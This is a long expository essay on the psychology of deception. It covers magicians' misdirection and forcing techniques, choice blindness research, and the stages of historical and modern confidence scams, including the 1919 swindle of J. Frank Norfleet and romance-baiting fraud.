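Spectators who perceive everything correctly can still explain it wrongly. *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* lists deliberately raising suspicion about a false solution among the most powerful ways to protect a method. For example, a magician might hold one fist a little too tightly, so that the audience becomes sure the coin is inside and spends the trick checking that theory. He then opens the fist to show that it is empty.

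In an experiment that De Lucas and Duñabeitia review, researchers concluded that hearing a false explanation of a card trick once was enough to keep people from an obvious answer. All the cards in the trick were identical, but people had heard one false and unlikely explanation of it. When the researchers invited them to look for an alternative, 80% failed to find the real one and assumed that there was no simpler solution. The review doesn't give the failure rate for people who heard no false explanation, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how much harm the explanation did.

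Ruling out a wrong answer doesn't necessarily help people find the right one. In another experiment in the same review, researchers deliberately got people stuck by giving them two implausible explanations for each trick and telling them that both were wrong. Later hints helped them make progress again. This suggests that an honest opponent in an argument should do more than refute a false explanation, because the judge may also need a pointer towards the true one.

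Prior beliefs affect which clues people remember. De Lucas and Duñabeitia cite an early experiment in which people who didn't believe in paranormal phenomena were better than believers at remembering the details that could expose a trick. A spectator who has accepted the wrong kind of explanation may therefore remember fewer of the details that would help them reconsider it.

Confidence is an unreliable guide to who has the right answer, though it went with accuracy in one experiment where people watched magic tricks repeatedly and tried to solve them. Solutions that came suddenly were correct more often than those reached step by step, and people were more confident in them.

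In *Explanations of a magic trick across the life span*, De Lucas and Duñabeitia showed children and adults a 15-second silent video in which a magician seems to break a pen, then opens his hands to show that it has gone. The pen had shot inside his jacket, and the video contained a small clue, an object hitting his shirt. People could watch as often as they liked. They found that explanations became more plausible as children got older, while confidence fell during childhood and rose again in adulthood. Young children and older adults were both too confident in wrong explanations.

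People who spot a trick's method can still be wrong about how they spotted it, like the viewers who thought they had looked straight at something they had seen from the corner of an eye. People who fall for the vanishing ball explain an event that never happened. Those who thought they saw the ball leave the screen usually mentioned an accomplice, and those who thought they saw it vanish in view often blamed video editing. People also give sincere but false reasons for choices that a magician has steered. A detailed and confident account is therefore weak evidence that someone knows what happened, or how they came to believe it.

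### What knowing the secret removes

Only some of these errors disappear once people know what to look for. In *Never Repeat the Same Trick Twice—Unless it is Cognitively Impenetrable*, Ekroll, De Bruyckere and colleagues (2018) asked 40 people to watch eight tricks three times each and work out how they were done. Four tricks relied mainly on amodal completion and four mainly on misdirected attention. After the third viewing, no more than 19% had solved any given completion trick, while at least 42% had solved each attention trick.

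The attention tricks were easier from the start, which could have exaggerated the difference. So the researchers compared two tricks of each kind that between 5% and 10% of people solved on the first viewing, and repetition still helped much more with the attention tricks. The exact rates are less certain, because the participants were acquaintances of the researchers and because 25% of people in an earlier study solved what was probably the same rope trick after three viewings, compared with 6% in this one.

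Svalebjørg and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 75 people and added three tricks based on the illusion of absence. These were about as hard to solve as the completion tricks, and seeing them again helped just as little.

Both experiments measured whether people could find the secret, not whether the illusion survives once they know it. Svalebjørg and colleagues also asked how magical each trick felt. After people had solved the tricks, ratings didn't fall for the completion and absence tricks, and fell only modestly for the attention tricks. The researchers suggest that discovering a secret may itself produce a feeling of impossibility. If so, the ratings are weak evidence of what people were still seeing.

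More direct evidence comes from outside magic. Ekroll, Mertens and Wagemans (2018), in *Amodal Volume Completion and the Thin Building Illusion*, studied a tall pillar with a triangular base. From some positions it looks like a thin, flat sheet, even to people who know its true shape.

The evidence is weaker for the vanishing ball illusion. Thomas and Didierjean say repetition seems to eliminate it, but they base this on an unpublished result of their own. The table sorts the main kinds of error by how persistent they are.

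| Error | Example | Effect of seeing it again | Effect of knowing the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a visible event | Falling cigarette | Usually exposes the method | Makes the event easier to see |
| Seeing an expected event that didn't happen | Vanishing ball | Seems to end the illusion | Little direct evidence |
| Filling in a hidden part | Half-shell that looks like a ball | Rarely exposes the method | The false appearance remains |
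| Experiencing a hidden space as empty | Cigarette behind a finger | Rarely exposes the method | The false appearance probably remains |
| Accepting a false explanation | Trick with identical cards | Little direct evidence | Corrects the explanation |

People can still see a false appearance after learning the truth without being misled by it. Someone who has handled the half-shell may still see a ball, but they won't bet that it is solid. The appearance misleads people before they learn the truth, by making the true explanation hard to think of. In Svalebjørg and colleagues' study, the cigarette is only behind a finger, but most people never consider looking there.

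## Forcing: steering choices that feel free

When a spectator picks a card or cuts the deck, the magician has often already decided the outcome. A force is a procedure that makes a spectator's apparently free choice come out as the magician wants. According to Pailhès and Kuhn in *Mind control trick*, a successful force must change what people decide or what they end up with, and they must still feel free.

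Magicians' forces can be divided into outcome forces and decision forces. In an outcome force, people decide freely, but their decision makes no difference to what they get. In a decision force, the magician makes people more likely to choose one option but can't guarantee that they will. Most forces that magicians use are outcome forces.

Equivoque, or the magician's choice, is a powerful example. The magician puts a key and a wallet on the table, wants the spectator to end up with the key, and asks her to touch one of them. If she touches the key, she keeps it. If she touches the wallet, he takes it away, as if touching had meant discarding. He never said beforehand what touching would mean, and people rarely notice that it could have meant either. According to *Expertise in magicians* (Kuhn, Pailhes and Cole, 2025), repeating equivoque doesn't make it less effective, unlike most tricks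 that depend on distraction.

### Choices that make no difference

The criss-cross force is another outcome force. The magician secretly puts the card he wants on top of the deck. A spectator lifts off as many cards as she likes and puts them down beside the rest. The magician lays the bottom part of the deck crosswise on top of the part she lifted off, then asks her name or makes some other small talk. He then picks up the upper packet and tells her to take the card she cut to, pointing at the top card of the lower packet. This is the original top card, wherever she cut.

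Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, tried this on 30 people in a university café. Another 30 went through almost the same steps, but the experimenter stacked the packets the other way round, so they got the card they had cut to. Only two of the 30 people in the forced group realised that their cut hadn't mattered, even when the experimenter revealed that she knew their card and asked how she might have done it. The two groups felt about equally in control of which card they got, rating their control at 47 out of 100 on average overall.

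That score is low for a free choice. In a later experiment, people who gave low scores explained that the experimenter had told them which card to take, or that they couldn't see its face. The scale does measure something relevant, because people who saw through the force felt less in control than those who didn't. But equal scores in the two groups are weaker evidence of a perfect illusion than the two-in-30 figure.

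Magic books advise a pause and a distraction before the spectator takes the card. Pailhès and Kuhn repeated the force with 90 people. They left out the distraction for some and both the distraction and the pause for others. Four people saw through the force, including two who had watched the version with both. The experiment shows that the force works on most people without a distraction. It can't show that a distraction is useless, because so few people caught on that there was almost no room for one to help.

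The researchers then tried to give the method away by numbering the backs of the cards, so that anyone could see that the card had been on top from the start. Only five of 30 people realised. For another 30, the experimenter also left out the cross and just pointed to the top card of the packet each person had just lifted off. Fourteen realised. Those who didn't typically said they had expected to get the card they cut to, and hadn't paid attention to the numbers.

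Pailhès and Kuhn suggest that people replace an unfamiliar procedure with a familiar one, cutting the deck and getting the card at the cut. That would explain why the cross helps, and why most people remembered the steps wrongly afterwards. It explains less about the version without the cross, where there was nothing unfamiliar to replace. Perhaps people had no reason to check, since they were picking a card in a café and nothing depended on it.

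### Defending a choice one didn't make

In some outcome forces, the magician secretly swaps the object that the spectator chose. Johansson and colleagues tested this kind of swap in a 2005 experiment. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. Each card had the other face hidden behind it, so on some trials the experimenter could use sleight of hand to give people the face they had turned down. People noticed on only about a quarter of these trials. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they hadn't chosen.

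The researchers called this choice blindness, the failure to notice that you have been given something other than what you chose. Nobody had interfered with the original choice, but the swap showed how readily people will justify a choice they never made. Pailhès and Kuhn point out that an explanation based on the rejected picture can't be the real reason for the decision.

Researchers later reported choice blindness for the taste of jam, the smell of tea and financial decisions. Politics looks like a harder test, because people are supposed to know where they stand. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Johansson and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a political survey. People missed most of the changes, and many then became more open to voting for the other side. But Rieznik and colleagues found no change in voting intentions in a large experiment of this kind in Argentina,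 published in 2017. It seems easier to get people to defend an altered answer for a few minutes than to change what they do afterwards.

### Making one choice more likely

In the placement force, the magician lays four cards face down in a row and asks someone to push one forward. The third card from the left is the easiest to reach with the right hand. Kuhn, Pailhes and Lan tested this on 60 students in *Forcing you to experience wonder*, with a prediction already written on the back of the consent form. Sixty per cent took the third card, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Among students who used their right hand, 66% took the third card, and those who took it guessed on average that only 38% of people would choose the same one. Magicians predict quite accurately how often this force succeeds, but they are wrong about why a different one, the criss-cross force, works.

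Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, repeated the placement force in two experiments with 100 people each, and 55% and 48% took the third card. In the second experiment, 60% took it when the experimenter asked them to push a card towards her, but only 36% did when she asked them to choose a card and then push it. The added instruction to choose removed about two-thirds of the force's advantage over chance, even though no one was warned about the force. Many of those who avoided the third card said they had thought of taking it and then changed their minds.

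How easily people can reach a card probably matters most when they have nothing else to go on, as with the backs of four identical cards. In a different card force, the position of the cards had no significant effect, but reverse psychology did (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2023, *Don't read this paper!*).

Other decision forces control timing. In the classic force, the magician spreads the cards and moves them so that the target card is under the spectator's fingers just as she takes one. In the visual riffle force, he flips through the deck in front of her, showing one card for slightly longer than the rest, and asks her to remember one she saw. In *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?* (Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues, 2013), a professional magician tried both on 31 people in a shopping mall. The riffle worked on 14 and the classic force on 17. Other researchers had a 98% success rate with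 a live riffle, so success must depend heavily on the performer and the exact technique.

The shopping mall results give no sign that some spectators are generally easier to force than others, though magicians often say so. In this small sample, both forces worked on eight people, the number expected by chance if success with one force was unrelated to success with the other.

Shalom and colleagues also filmed 103 riffles and timed every card. Differences in how long a card was visible didn't affect choices below about 120 milliseconds. Between 120 and 200 milliseconds, a longer look made people up to ten times as likely to choose a card, raising its chances to about 10%, and they felt no less free. Beyond 200 milliseconds the force became much stronger, but people began to report that the magician had forced the card. So this force has a range in which it works unnoticed, and pushing harder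 gives it away. (A machine-learning system trained to steer choices could probably find such a range more precisely than a magician can by feel.)

### Priming a playing card

The British mentalist Derren Brown devised a force that uses only words and gestures and is meant to make people think of the three of diamonds. The performer says she will transmit a card by thought. She outlines a diamond shape with her hands while asking people to imagine a screen, draws small threes in the air, and points to three places where the symbols on the card would be.

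Pailhès and Kuhn, in *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, showed this to 90 people, some live and some on video. Sixteen of them, or 18%, named the three of diamonds, compared with about two expected by chance. None of the 23 people who watched a version without the gestures named it. The performance mainly influenced which number people chose, with 39% naming a three of some suit. The increase in diamonds was too small to be reliable. The live performance did no better than the video. In another of their studies, with 240 people, 15% named the card.

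If chance accounts for about two of the 16, the performance probably changed the other 14 people's choices. Yet only three of the 16 said they knew why they had chosen the card. One person explained, "I always seem to count in 3s, and diamond because I hate jewellery". Almost three-quarters of all participants had noticed at least some of the gestures, but noticing them made no measurable difference. They evidently saw the hands move but did not see the movement as an attempt to influence them.

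The evidence from outside this laboratory is thin. Hafeez, in *Replication Study*, describes a student replication as successful, but only one of the 16 people who saw the gestures named the card, compared with none of the 17 who didn't. A difference of one person is no evidence either way. Cole and Millett are sceptical of the original finding, but they tested a different idea credited to Brown, that the syllable "king" in a word such as "thinking" leads people to choose a king. The syllable had no reliable effect on 103 people who heard the instruction or on 600 who read it. Among the readers, 21% chose a king when the instruction contained the syllable and 19% when it didn't.

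The table compares the forces. The ratings measure how free people felt, except for the criss-cross force, where they measure control over the card.

| Force | Success rate | Chance | Felt freedom or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criss-cross | Always gives the forced card; 2 of 30 people saw through it | 2% | 47 out of 100 on average, with no clear difference between forced and real choices |
| Placement | 60%, then 55% and 48% | 25% | 9.0 out of 10 if forced, 8.6 if not (right hand only) |
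| Classic | 55% | 2% | 8.7 out of 10 if forced, 9.1 if not |
| Visual riffle | 45%, and 98% in another study | 2% | 8.5 out of 10 if forced, 8.8 if not |
| Words and gestures | 18% | 2% | 83.5 out of 100 if forced, 80 if not |

The psychologist Geoff Cole has argued that research on forcing exaggerates how much magicians influence decisions. These figures partly support him. The criss-cross force never fails because it controls what follows from the decision without influencing the decision itself. The forces that do change decisions can fail often, and the experiments tested them on choices people had little reason to care about. Pailhès and Kuhn reply that other work from their laboratory extends some of the principles to choices where people have stronger preferences, such as holiday destinations.

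### How failures disappear

A mind-reader who was right 18% of the time would not impress an audience. The priming force is less reliable than most forces, and magicians rarely use it. According to Pailhès and Kuhn, when magicians do perform a trick that is likely to fail, they always have a backup plan.

In the shopping-mall experiment, a backup plan hid the magician's failed forces. When a force failed, he used sleight of hand to produce the card the spectator had actually chosen. He then performed two more feats that involved no force. In one, he asked for a number, secretly wrote it down, and revealed it as a prediction. None of the 31 people caught any of the sleights. They saw four successes out of four and couldn't tell which ones came from influencing their choice.

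A mentalist can also predict an answer that people would have given anyway, then claim to have planted it. Many people say seven when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and magicians have relied on this for centuries, according to *On the cognitive bases of illusionism*.

### Tricks presented as psychology

Some magicians present an ordinary trick, done with something like a hidden compartment, as psychological influence. Brown has said he can get shopkeepers to accept blank paper as payment, even for expensive jewellery, and to give him change. In one of his television shows, described by Cole and Millett, he seems to persuade a group of people to rob a cash delivery van after several days of subtle cues, including the letters "KASH" on a seminar slide.

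Brown has also said that many magicians are skilled at cold reading, which means working out facts about a stranger from their appearance and reactions. A cold reader normally fishes for information, passes over the misses and follows up the hits. In a 2011 video, Brown approaches a stranger in a town centre and seems to know that he works in a police station and would like to be a professional golfer. Brown does this in less than two minutes without fishing, and the stranger says almost nothing. Cold reading is a real skill, but it can't produce such specific details from so little information.

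Magicians aren't expected to reveal their methods during a show, but explanations that credit suggestion become a problem when performers repeat them in educational talks or psychologists take them as descriptions of how a trick works. Some performers may believe their own explanations, since people tend to overestimate how much control they have over events. Viewers who accept them will think suggestion is much more powerful than experiments have found. These explanations also help protect the trick, because people wondering about subliminal cues are less likely to look for a hidden compartment.

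## The long con, stage by stage

A magician who forces a card has to steer one decision, and can switch to another trick if the force fails. A long con depends on a series of decisions over days or months, and the mark could walk away at any of them. Con artists therefore arrange the decisions so that each one seems reasonable to someone who has made the previous one.

### Two lists of stages

Edward Smith's *Confessions of a Confidence Man* (1923) divides a con into six steps. The con artists begin with preparation, or "foundation work", and then approach the mark. In the build-up, they show the mark a way to profit. Next comes the convincer, a small gain, real or apparent, that serves as proof that the scheme works. The "hurrah" is a sudden crisis that forces the mark to decide at once. In the "in-and-in", an accomplice who seems to be an outsider puts money into the same scheme. Smith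 notes that con artists may skip steps or change their order.

In *The Big Con*, the linguist David Maurer (1940), who studied criminal slang, listed ten stages he had learned about by talking to con men. The con men find a well-off victim, win his trust and steer him to a partner called the inside man, who explains how to make a lot of money dishonestly. They let him make a profit, work out how much he can raise, and send him home to get it. Then they take it, get him out of the way quietly, and make sure the police do nothing.

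Smith's list has no step for what happens once the money is gone, while Maurer's has two. Maurer has no separate step for the crisis or for an accomplice's stake, but both appear in the swindles he describes. The two lists merge into eight stages:

1. The gang chooses a mark and prepares the ground.
2. One member meets the mark and wins his trust.
3. That member introduces another, who describes a way to make money.
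4. The mark receives a convincer.
5. The gang finds out how much the mark can raise, and a crisis makes that sum urgent. Accomplices may put in money too.
6. The mark goes home to fetch the money.
7. The gang takes it.
8. The mark leaves quietly, and the police take no action.

### The big store

In the cons that Maurer studied, the gang usually took the money in a "big store", which was a fake gambling club or broker's office where the staff and customers were all accomplices. He traces the idea to Ben Marks, who ran three-card Monte on the streets of Cheyenne, Wyoming, after the railway arrived in 1867. Marks had too much competition, so he opened a shop with attractive goods in the window, each priced at a dollar. People who came in for a bargain found Monte games in progress, and Marks didn't sell the goods. Other grifters copied him, and one in Chicago found that selling cheap goods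 for a dollar made more money than Monte. His shop grew into a department store.

Marks later ran a fight store in Council Bluffs, Iowa. His roper, the gang member who finds marks and brings them in, posed as secretary to a millionaire who travelled with his own boxer and bet heavily on him. The secretary told the mark that his employer mistreated him, and that he had arranged for the boxer to fake a knockout in the tenth round. He said he couldn't bet against his employer, so he needed someone with money to place the bet and share the winnings. The story's crookedness helps the gang because it explains why the bet can't lose and why a stranger would share it, and it gives the mark a reason not to ask anyone's advice.

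Buck Boatwright, who ran fight stores in Missouri and Kansas, made the evidence shown to the mark more convincing. While the millionaire called for bets, the roper secretly passed the mark several hundred dollars of the millionaire's money to start betting with. Accomplices bet too, and Boatwright put all the money in a small safe against the wall. An assistant in the next room took the money out through a second door at the back of the safe and gave it to another accomplice to bet. The mark could watch the same notes go in twice and think the pot was growing.

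In the sixth round, the millionaire's boxer hit his opponent over the heart, and the man fell with blood spurting from his mouth. The millionaire's "doctor" pronounced him dead. Prize fights were illegal in most states, so everyone hurried out of town before the police could arrest them as accessories to manslaughter. The mark had lost his bet without seeing any sign of a swindle. An independent doctor would have found the boxer alive, but the mark was unlikely to send for one while he feared a manslaughter charge.

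### A rancher in Dallas

In November 1919, five men led by Joseph Furey used a stock-market version of the con on J. Frank Norfleet, a Texas rancher. In *The Mark Inside* (2012), the historian Amy Reading describes the swindle as a play in nine acts. Gangs had practically perfected the routine by then, according to *Meet Bernie Madoff's ancestors* (2012), Fortune's account of her book. Norfleet's own account, *Norfleet* (1924), needs some caution because The Paris Review's *Something for Nothing* finds too many astounding coincidences in it, though mostly in what he did after the swindle.

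Much of the action took place in hotels, where real guests and staff made up the background. Reno Hamlin found marks by hanging around stations and hotels, listening to conversations and reading registers over the counter. He wanted a self-made man who could raise $20,000 to $50,000 in a day or two but wasn't rich enough to leave such decisions to bankers and accountants. He also wanted someone from out of town, who couldn't easily consult his own banker and was unlikely to run into the gang later.

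Hamlin, dressed as a countryman, told Norfleet that he had recently admired a carload of mules, which turned out to be Norfleet's own, and offered to buy a similar load. He then introduced W. B. Spencer as a buyer for a land company in Minneapolis. Spencer showed little interest in Norfleet's land at first, but came back keen the next day and offered to share his hotel room. To Norfleet, both men looked like possible buyers, and neither had asked him for money.

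Spencer then took Norfleet to another hotel to meet his boss, and secretly slipped a wallet into Norfleet's chair. It held $240, a copy of a $100,000 bond, a code card and a membership card for a firm called United Brokers, all in the name of J. B. Stetson. Spencer asked what they should do, and Norfleet said they should return it. "Stetson" was Furey, who was staying upstairs. Norfleet wouldn't hand over the wallet until Furey had described the contents in detail. Norfleet refused a $100 reward, although Spencer took his.

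Norfleet had made a sensible check, and Furey passed it because the gang had packed the wallet. The check could show whose wallet it was, but not why it was in the chair. Since Norfleet had gone looking for Furey, he had less reason to wonder what Furey wanted from him. Reading compares this to the one-ahead, a technique in which the magician starts the trick before the audience knows it has begun. She thinks Norfleet had no defence, because nobody in his position would guess that strangers had staged all this for him. Many magic tricks are hard to detect for the same reason.

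Furey said that United Brokers worked for a secret group of Wall Street firms that could move prices on the smaller exchanges, and that he received their plans in coded telegrams and traded ahead of them. He also produced a letter from the company warning him not to talk to reporters, which gave a reason for the secrecy.

### The convincer

Furey offered to invest the $100 that Norfleet had refused and let Norfleet keep any profit. About 20 minutes later, Furey counted $800 into Norfleet's hand, according to Reading in *When swindlers worked the Big Con on stock investors* (West Hawaii Today, 2013).

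The money was real, but the gang soon got it back. The next day, according to *Norfleet*, Furey showed Norfleet round the Stock Exchange, including the window where traders handed in their bids. A man asked Norfleet if he was a member and, when he said no, told him to leave. Whether or not the man was an accomplice, he kept Norfleet from seeing an order go through. Back at the hotel, Norfleet said he wanted to drop out. Spencer replied that he knew the business and would place the orders himself. Furey then asked if he should invest the $800, and Norfleet agreed.

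A payment like this can mislead someone who reasons correctly. Suppose that before it arrived, Norfleet thought there was a 5% chance that the tips were genuine, a 94% chance that they were worthless, and a 1% chance that Furey was a swindler who would pay him to win his trust. Suppose also that a worthless tip makes a profit one time in 20, while the other two explanations guarantee a payment. These numbers are invented, but Bayes' rule then gives the following:

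| Explanation | Before any payment | After one payment | After two payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine tips | 5% | 47% | 80% |
| Worthless tips | 94% | 44% | 4% |
| Swindle | 1% | 9% | 16% |

The payments almost rule out worthless tips, the usual worry for a businessman. But genuine tips remain five times as likely as a swindle, because he would be paid the same either way. More payments wouldn't change that ratio. Someone who began by thinking a swindle was five times as likely as genuine tips would be 80% sure of a swindle after the same two payments.

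A convincer is also a poor test, because it shows only that the mark can withdraw a small sum, and the gang plans to pay out small sums and keep large ones. A more cautious mark might repeat the test several times and learn nothing more.

According to Reading, it is a truism among con men that no mark has ever resisted the convincer. This is weak evidence of its power, since con men have little reason to tell stories about marks who took their winnings and went home.

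### Sending the mark home

Over the next few days, the gang brought Norfleet bundles that looked like cash but were mostly newsprint between real notes. His share of the profits seemed to reach $28,000. Then a man calling himself the secretary of the exchange burst in and said he would have to seize the profits because Norfleet had been trading illegally without being a member. Furey asked if Norfleet could keep them by paying the deposit required of members, and the secretary agreed. The gang gently asked how much Norfleet could raise, and he said $20,000.

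After the crisis, Norfleet had to decide whether to put down a $20,000 deposit to recover money he thought he had already won, not whether to bet $20,000 on a stranger's stock tips. If the deposit would be returned along with the $28,000, paying it was a good bet for anyone who thought there was more than about a 42% chance that the offer was honest. That calculation ignores how much losing $20,000 would hurt, but it shows how little he needed to trust the gang by then.

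Sending him home was still risky for the gang, because his wife and his banker were there. Spencer went with him. While Spencer ate Eliza Norfleet's baked ham, her husband went to the bank. The Fayette County Record, a Texas newspaper, reports that a banker in Plainview lent him the money. Seeing the adviser the gang had hoped to keep him away from didn't save him. The banker could judge whether Norfleet was able to repay a loan, but would have needed the whole story to judge the scheme.

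The gang then repeated the scheme in Fort Worth. Furey offered another tip, the winnings came to $160,000, and the fifth member of the gang froze them in the name of the local exchange. The Paris Review puts the total that Norfleet fetched from home at $45,000. His earlier decisions may have made the second round easier to believe, because to see it as a fraud he would have had to accept that the first deposit was gone too.

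### Why marks stay silent

According to Maurer, con men and police officials agreed that about 90% of victims never complained to the police. The police could only guess how many victims never came to them, but even a rough figure suggests that the con men's exit usually worked.

Marks had practical reasons to stay silent. Some thought they had simply lost a bet. Others would have had to admit to taking part in a crooked scheme, and in many places the gang had bribed the police.

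In *On Cooling the Mark Out*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1952) added another reason why marks stay silent. Many think of themselves as shrewd in business. People normally protect a belief like that with excuses, such as never having had a fair chance. But a mark who joins a sure thing gives up those excuses, because he expects to prove how shrewd he is. When the money disappears, he has nothing left to protect the belief. If he says nothing, he has failed only in his own eyes, whereas complaining would let everyone else find out.

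Gangs sometimes helped this along by leaving a member behind to "cool the mark out", which means consoling him until he accepts the loss. This member had usually befriended the mark earlier, so he had a natural reason to stay. He might let the mark rage until he tired himself out. He might also stall by suggesting there was still a slight chance the money wasn't lost, which gave the mark time to get used to the idea before he was certain.

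Goffman was mainly interested in how people accept ordinary failures, such as losing a job or a fiancé, and he used the con as a model. He didn't interview victims, so his essay offers a plausible explanation of their silence but doesn't test it. Much of the silence might be due to fear of prosecution and bribed police rather than injured pride.

Norfleet wasn't cooled out. When Furey failed to meet him at a hotel one morning, Norfleet realised what had happened and set off after the gang. By his own account he caught all five, had more than 70 other con artists arrested, and helped to break up a ring in Denver. He also toured the vaudeville circuit with the story. He had returned a stranger's wallet and refused the reward, so he could present himself as an honest man whom criminals had robbed. That may have made it easier for him to speak up than it was for a victim who had tried to fix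 a boxing match.

Victims' silence also helps the next gang. Hundreds of teams were working the big con in American cities in the 1900s and 1910s, so a well-informed visitor to Dallas would have thought a stranger with secret stock tips was far more likely to be a swindler than to be generous. But if nine victims in ten say nothing, few people learn how common the con is. The next mark then underestimates the chance of a swindle, which makes the convincer more persuasive.

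### The checks that would have worked

At each stage, Norfleet could have learned the truth by asking someone outside the gang an ordinary question.

| Stage | What would have exposed the gang | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the land buyer | Contacting the company in Minneapolis | Spencer did the telegraphing and produced the replies |
| Finding the wallet | Asking how it got into the chair | Returning it seemed obvious and urgent |
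| Hearing about United Brokers | Asking a banker or broker about the firm | His banker was far away, and the scheme was secret |
| Receiving the $800 | Seeing the exchange's record of the trade | Only members could go in |
| Winning $28,000 | Counting the notes or taking them to a bank | The "secretary" seized them |
| Paying the deposit | Asking the exchange who its secretary was | The exchange seemed to be accusing him of a crime |
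| Borrowing the money | Telling his banker the whole story | Spencer was with him, and the scheme depended on secrecy |

None of these obstacles looked suspicious in itself, since exchanges did exclude outsiders and traders do keep their plans to themselves. Norfleet also had many seemingly separate sources that agreed with each other: a countryman, a land buyer, a broker, a company letter, some telegrams and an official. If these had been independent, each would have made the others more believable. Since they all came from Furey's gang, together they were no better evidence than Furey's word, just as the winners around a Monte table are no better evidence than the operator's word.

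He should have been more suspicious of a stranger offering a guaranteed profit. But the idea wasn't absurd in 1919, when newspapers had been full of stories about insiders making fortunes by manipulating markets, and most people couldn't afford to trade. His main mistake was to believe he had come across the evidence by himself. Thinking harder would not have helped much, because the gang had chosen the evidence he saw.

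### The same con by text message

In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster builds an intimate relationship, mostly by text, and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. They divide the scam into three phases: Hook, Line and Sinker. Because the study includes so few victims, it is better evidence of what the gangs do than of what their targets think.

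The Hook covers choosing and approaching a target. It often begins with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. In the first few conversations, the scammer asks about the target's job, family, daily routine and experience of investing, and the gang decides whether to continue. Hamlin had to get this kind of information by eavesdropping. The scammer then suggests moving to an encrypted app for privacy, which also hides the conversation from any social media company that might detect the fraud.

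During the Line, which lasts weeks or months, the scammer sends frequent messages and gradually brings up investing as something they could teach the victim. The persona is usually attractive, wealthy and self-made. A trafficking survivor described having to play a successful woman in the beauty industry. The gang chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it and because it made her seem not to need their money. If a victim insists on a video call, the gang may use deepfake software or a stand-in.

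Once the victim trusts the persona, senior operators take over for the Sinker stage. Spencer handed Norfleet on to Furey in a similar way, but here the victim may not know that someone new is typing. The victim joins an investment platform and makes some small gains, and the gang often lets them withdraw real money. A careful investor might test the platform this way, but a successful small withdrawal doesn't show that a large one will go through.

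The trading platform serves as the big store. Ben Marks needed a building, boxers and a crowd, but one trafficking victim told the researchers that a copy of a trading website costs a little over $200, including versions for phones and tablets. The website can display any profit the gang chooses, so the gang doesn't need to pad stacks of banknotes with newsprint. Maurer thought a con needed a dishonest mark, but a romance-baiting victim may believe the investment is legal.

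After the small gains, the operators press for larger and more urgent investments. When the victim tries to withdraw a large sum, the platform reports a frozen account, a system error or a fee that the victim must pay first. As with Norfleet's deposit, the victim pays the fee to release money that already seems to be theirs. The operators keep inventing reasons to pay until the victim runs out of money or stops replying. They don't need anyone to stay behind and console the victim, because they are in another country, and Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught.

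## Who falls for fraud: the pressures on victims and the selection of targets

A fraudster can make more money by putting more pressure on each mark, or by finding people who need less pressure. Furey's gang did both. Hamlin hung around hotels until he found a self-made man with money, and the others began their act only after that. It is hard to tell from a successful con how much the pressure and the selection each contributed. If cons succeed mainly through pressure, almost anyone could be a victim, but if selection matters more, victims may be unusual people.

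### Seven principles

Stajano and Wilson list seven principles, each describing a common pattern of behaviour and how hustlers exploit it. Their examples come from *The Real Hustle*, a television series Wilson worked on.

The distraction principle is that people absorbed in one thing don't notice what else is happening. A thief outside a café taps on the window and gestures to ask the mark for the time. While the mark holds up her watch, an accomplice inside takes the bag from under her chair. A mark's own goals can also distract her. One applicant at the fake recruitment agency concentrated so hard on filling in her form correctly that she never suspected the agency.

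Social compliance means obeying people who seem to have authority. In one con, Clement tried to buy an expensive necklace, and two hustlers posing as police officers arrested her for passing counterfeit money. They took the necklace and her cash away as evidence, and the jeweller thanked them. In another, Wilson played a policeman who caught a man buying a stolen car and ordered him to stay in his seat. The hustlers drove off with the car and the man's money, and he sat there for more than 20 minutes.

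People also lower their guard when others seem to be taking the same risk, which is the herd principle. In Ibiza, Conran offered two British tourists £500, worth about €700, for €200. Wilson posed as another tourist who wanted the deal but had only €100, so the marks went halves with him. All but the first and last notes were obvious fakes. The marks felt less foolish because Wilson seemed to have lost as much as they had. He also persuaded them that going to the police might bring a criminal gang after them.

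The dishonesty principle explains why victims keep quiet more than why they believe the fraudster. Wilson sold people a box that supposedly added £50 of credit to an Oyster card, which Londoners use to pay for public transport. He demonstrated it by secretly swapping the buyer's card for one that already had £50 on it. Buyers paid £200 and could hardly complain to the police, because they would have had to explain why they wanted the box.

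The deception principle is that hustlers can make people and things look like what the mark expects. The team built a fake cash machine with Clement inside to copy the cards, and collected the details of 25 cards in a couple of hours. People began queuing while the crew was still building the machine, with the door open. Practically every scam involves deception, so the principle does little to explain any particular one. The version of the list published in 2011 replaces it with kindness, people's willingness to help others. Kindness would also cover the café theft, where the mark was doing a stranger a favour.

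A scam with a £5 ring shows how fraudsters exploit need and greed. Clement lets a barman overhear that the ring is a £3,500 diamond, leaves, and then phones to say she has lost it. Wilson, posing as a customer, claims to have found it. Clement offers the finder £200, but the barman tells Wilson that the reward is £20. They settle on £50, which the barman pays Wilson from the till, and Clement never calls back. A barman who passed on her offer honestly would have lost nothing. Other victims are desperate rather than greedy, such as someone who needs money for an operation.

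Time pressure makes people rely on quick feelings and rules of thumb instead of comparing their options. In one scam, hustlers hire a hall and auction goods in slightly damaged boxes at very low prices. The bidding moves fast and shills win all the bargains, so the few real customers rush to buy something before it is too late.

Most of these habits are sensible. Nearly everyone in a police uniform is a police officer, and a cash machine on a busy street is usually real. Someone who always checked would be safer from hustlers but would have trouble getting through the day.

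### What a television series can establish

By 2009 *The Real Hustle* had shown several hundred scams, and Stajano and Wilson discuss 13 of them in detail. The presenters chose scams by researching which were most common in Britain. The results show what ordinary people will do when a con runs to the end, which researchers rarely get to see.

But nobody repeated each scam many times or varied one feature at a time, for example by running the same con with and without shills to find out how much they contribute. Stajano and Wilson used their own knowledge of each scam to decide which principles mattered in it, and they accept that the principles overlap. They were unsure at first whether time pressure was a weakness of victims or just a technique, and earlier drafts had only six principles. Victims had to agree to appear, and the producer cut one applicant, so the episodes can't show how often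 the scams fail.

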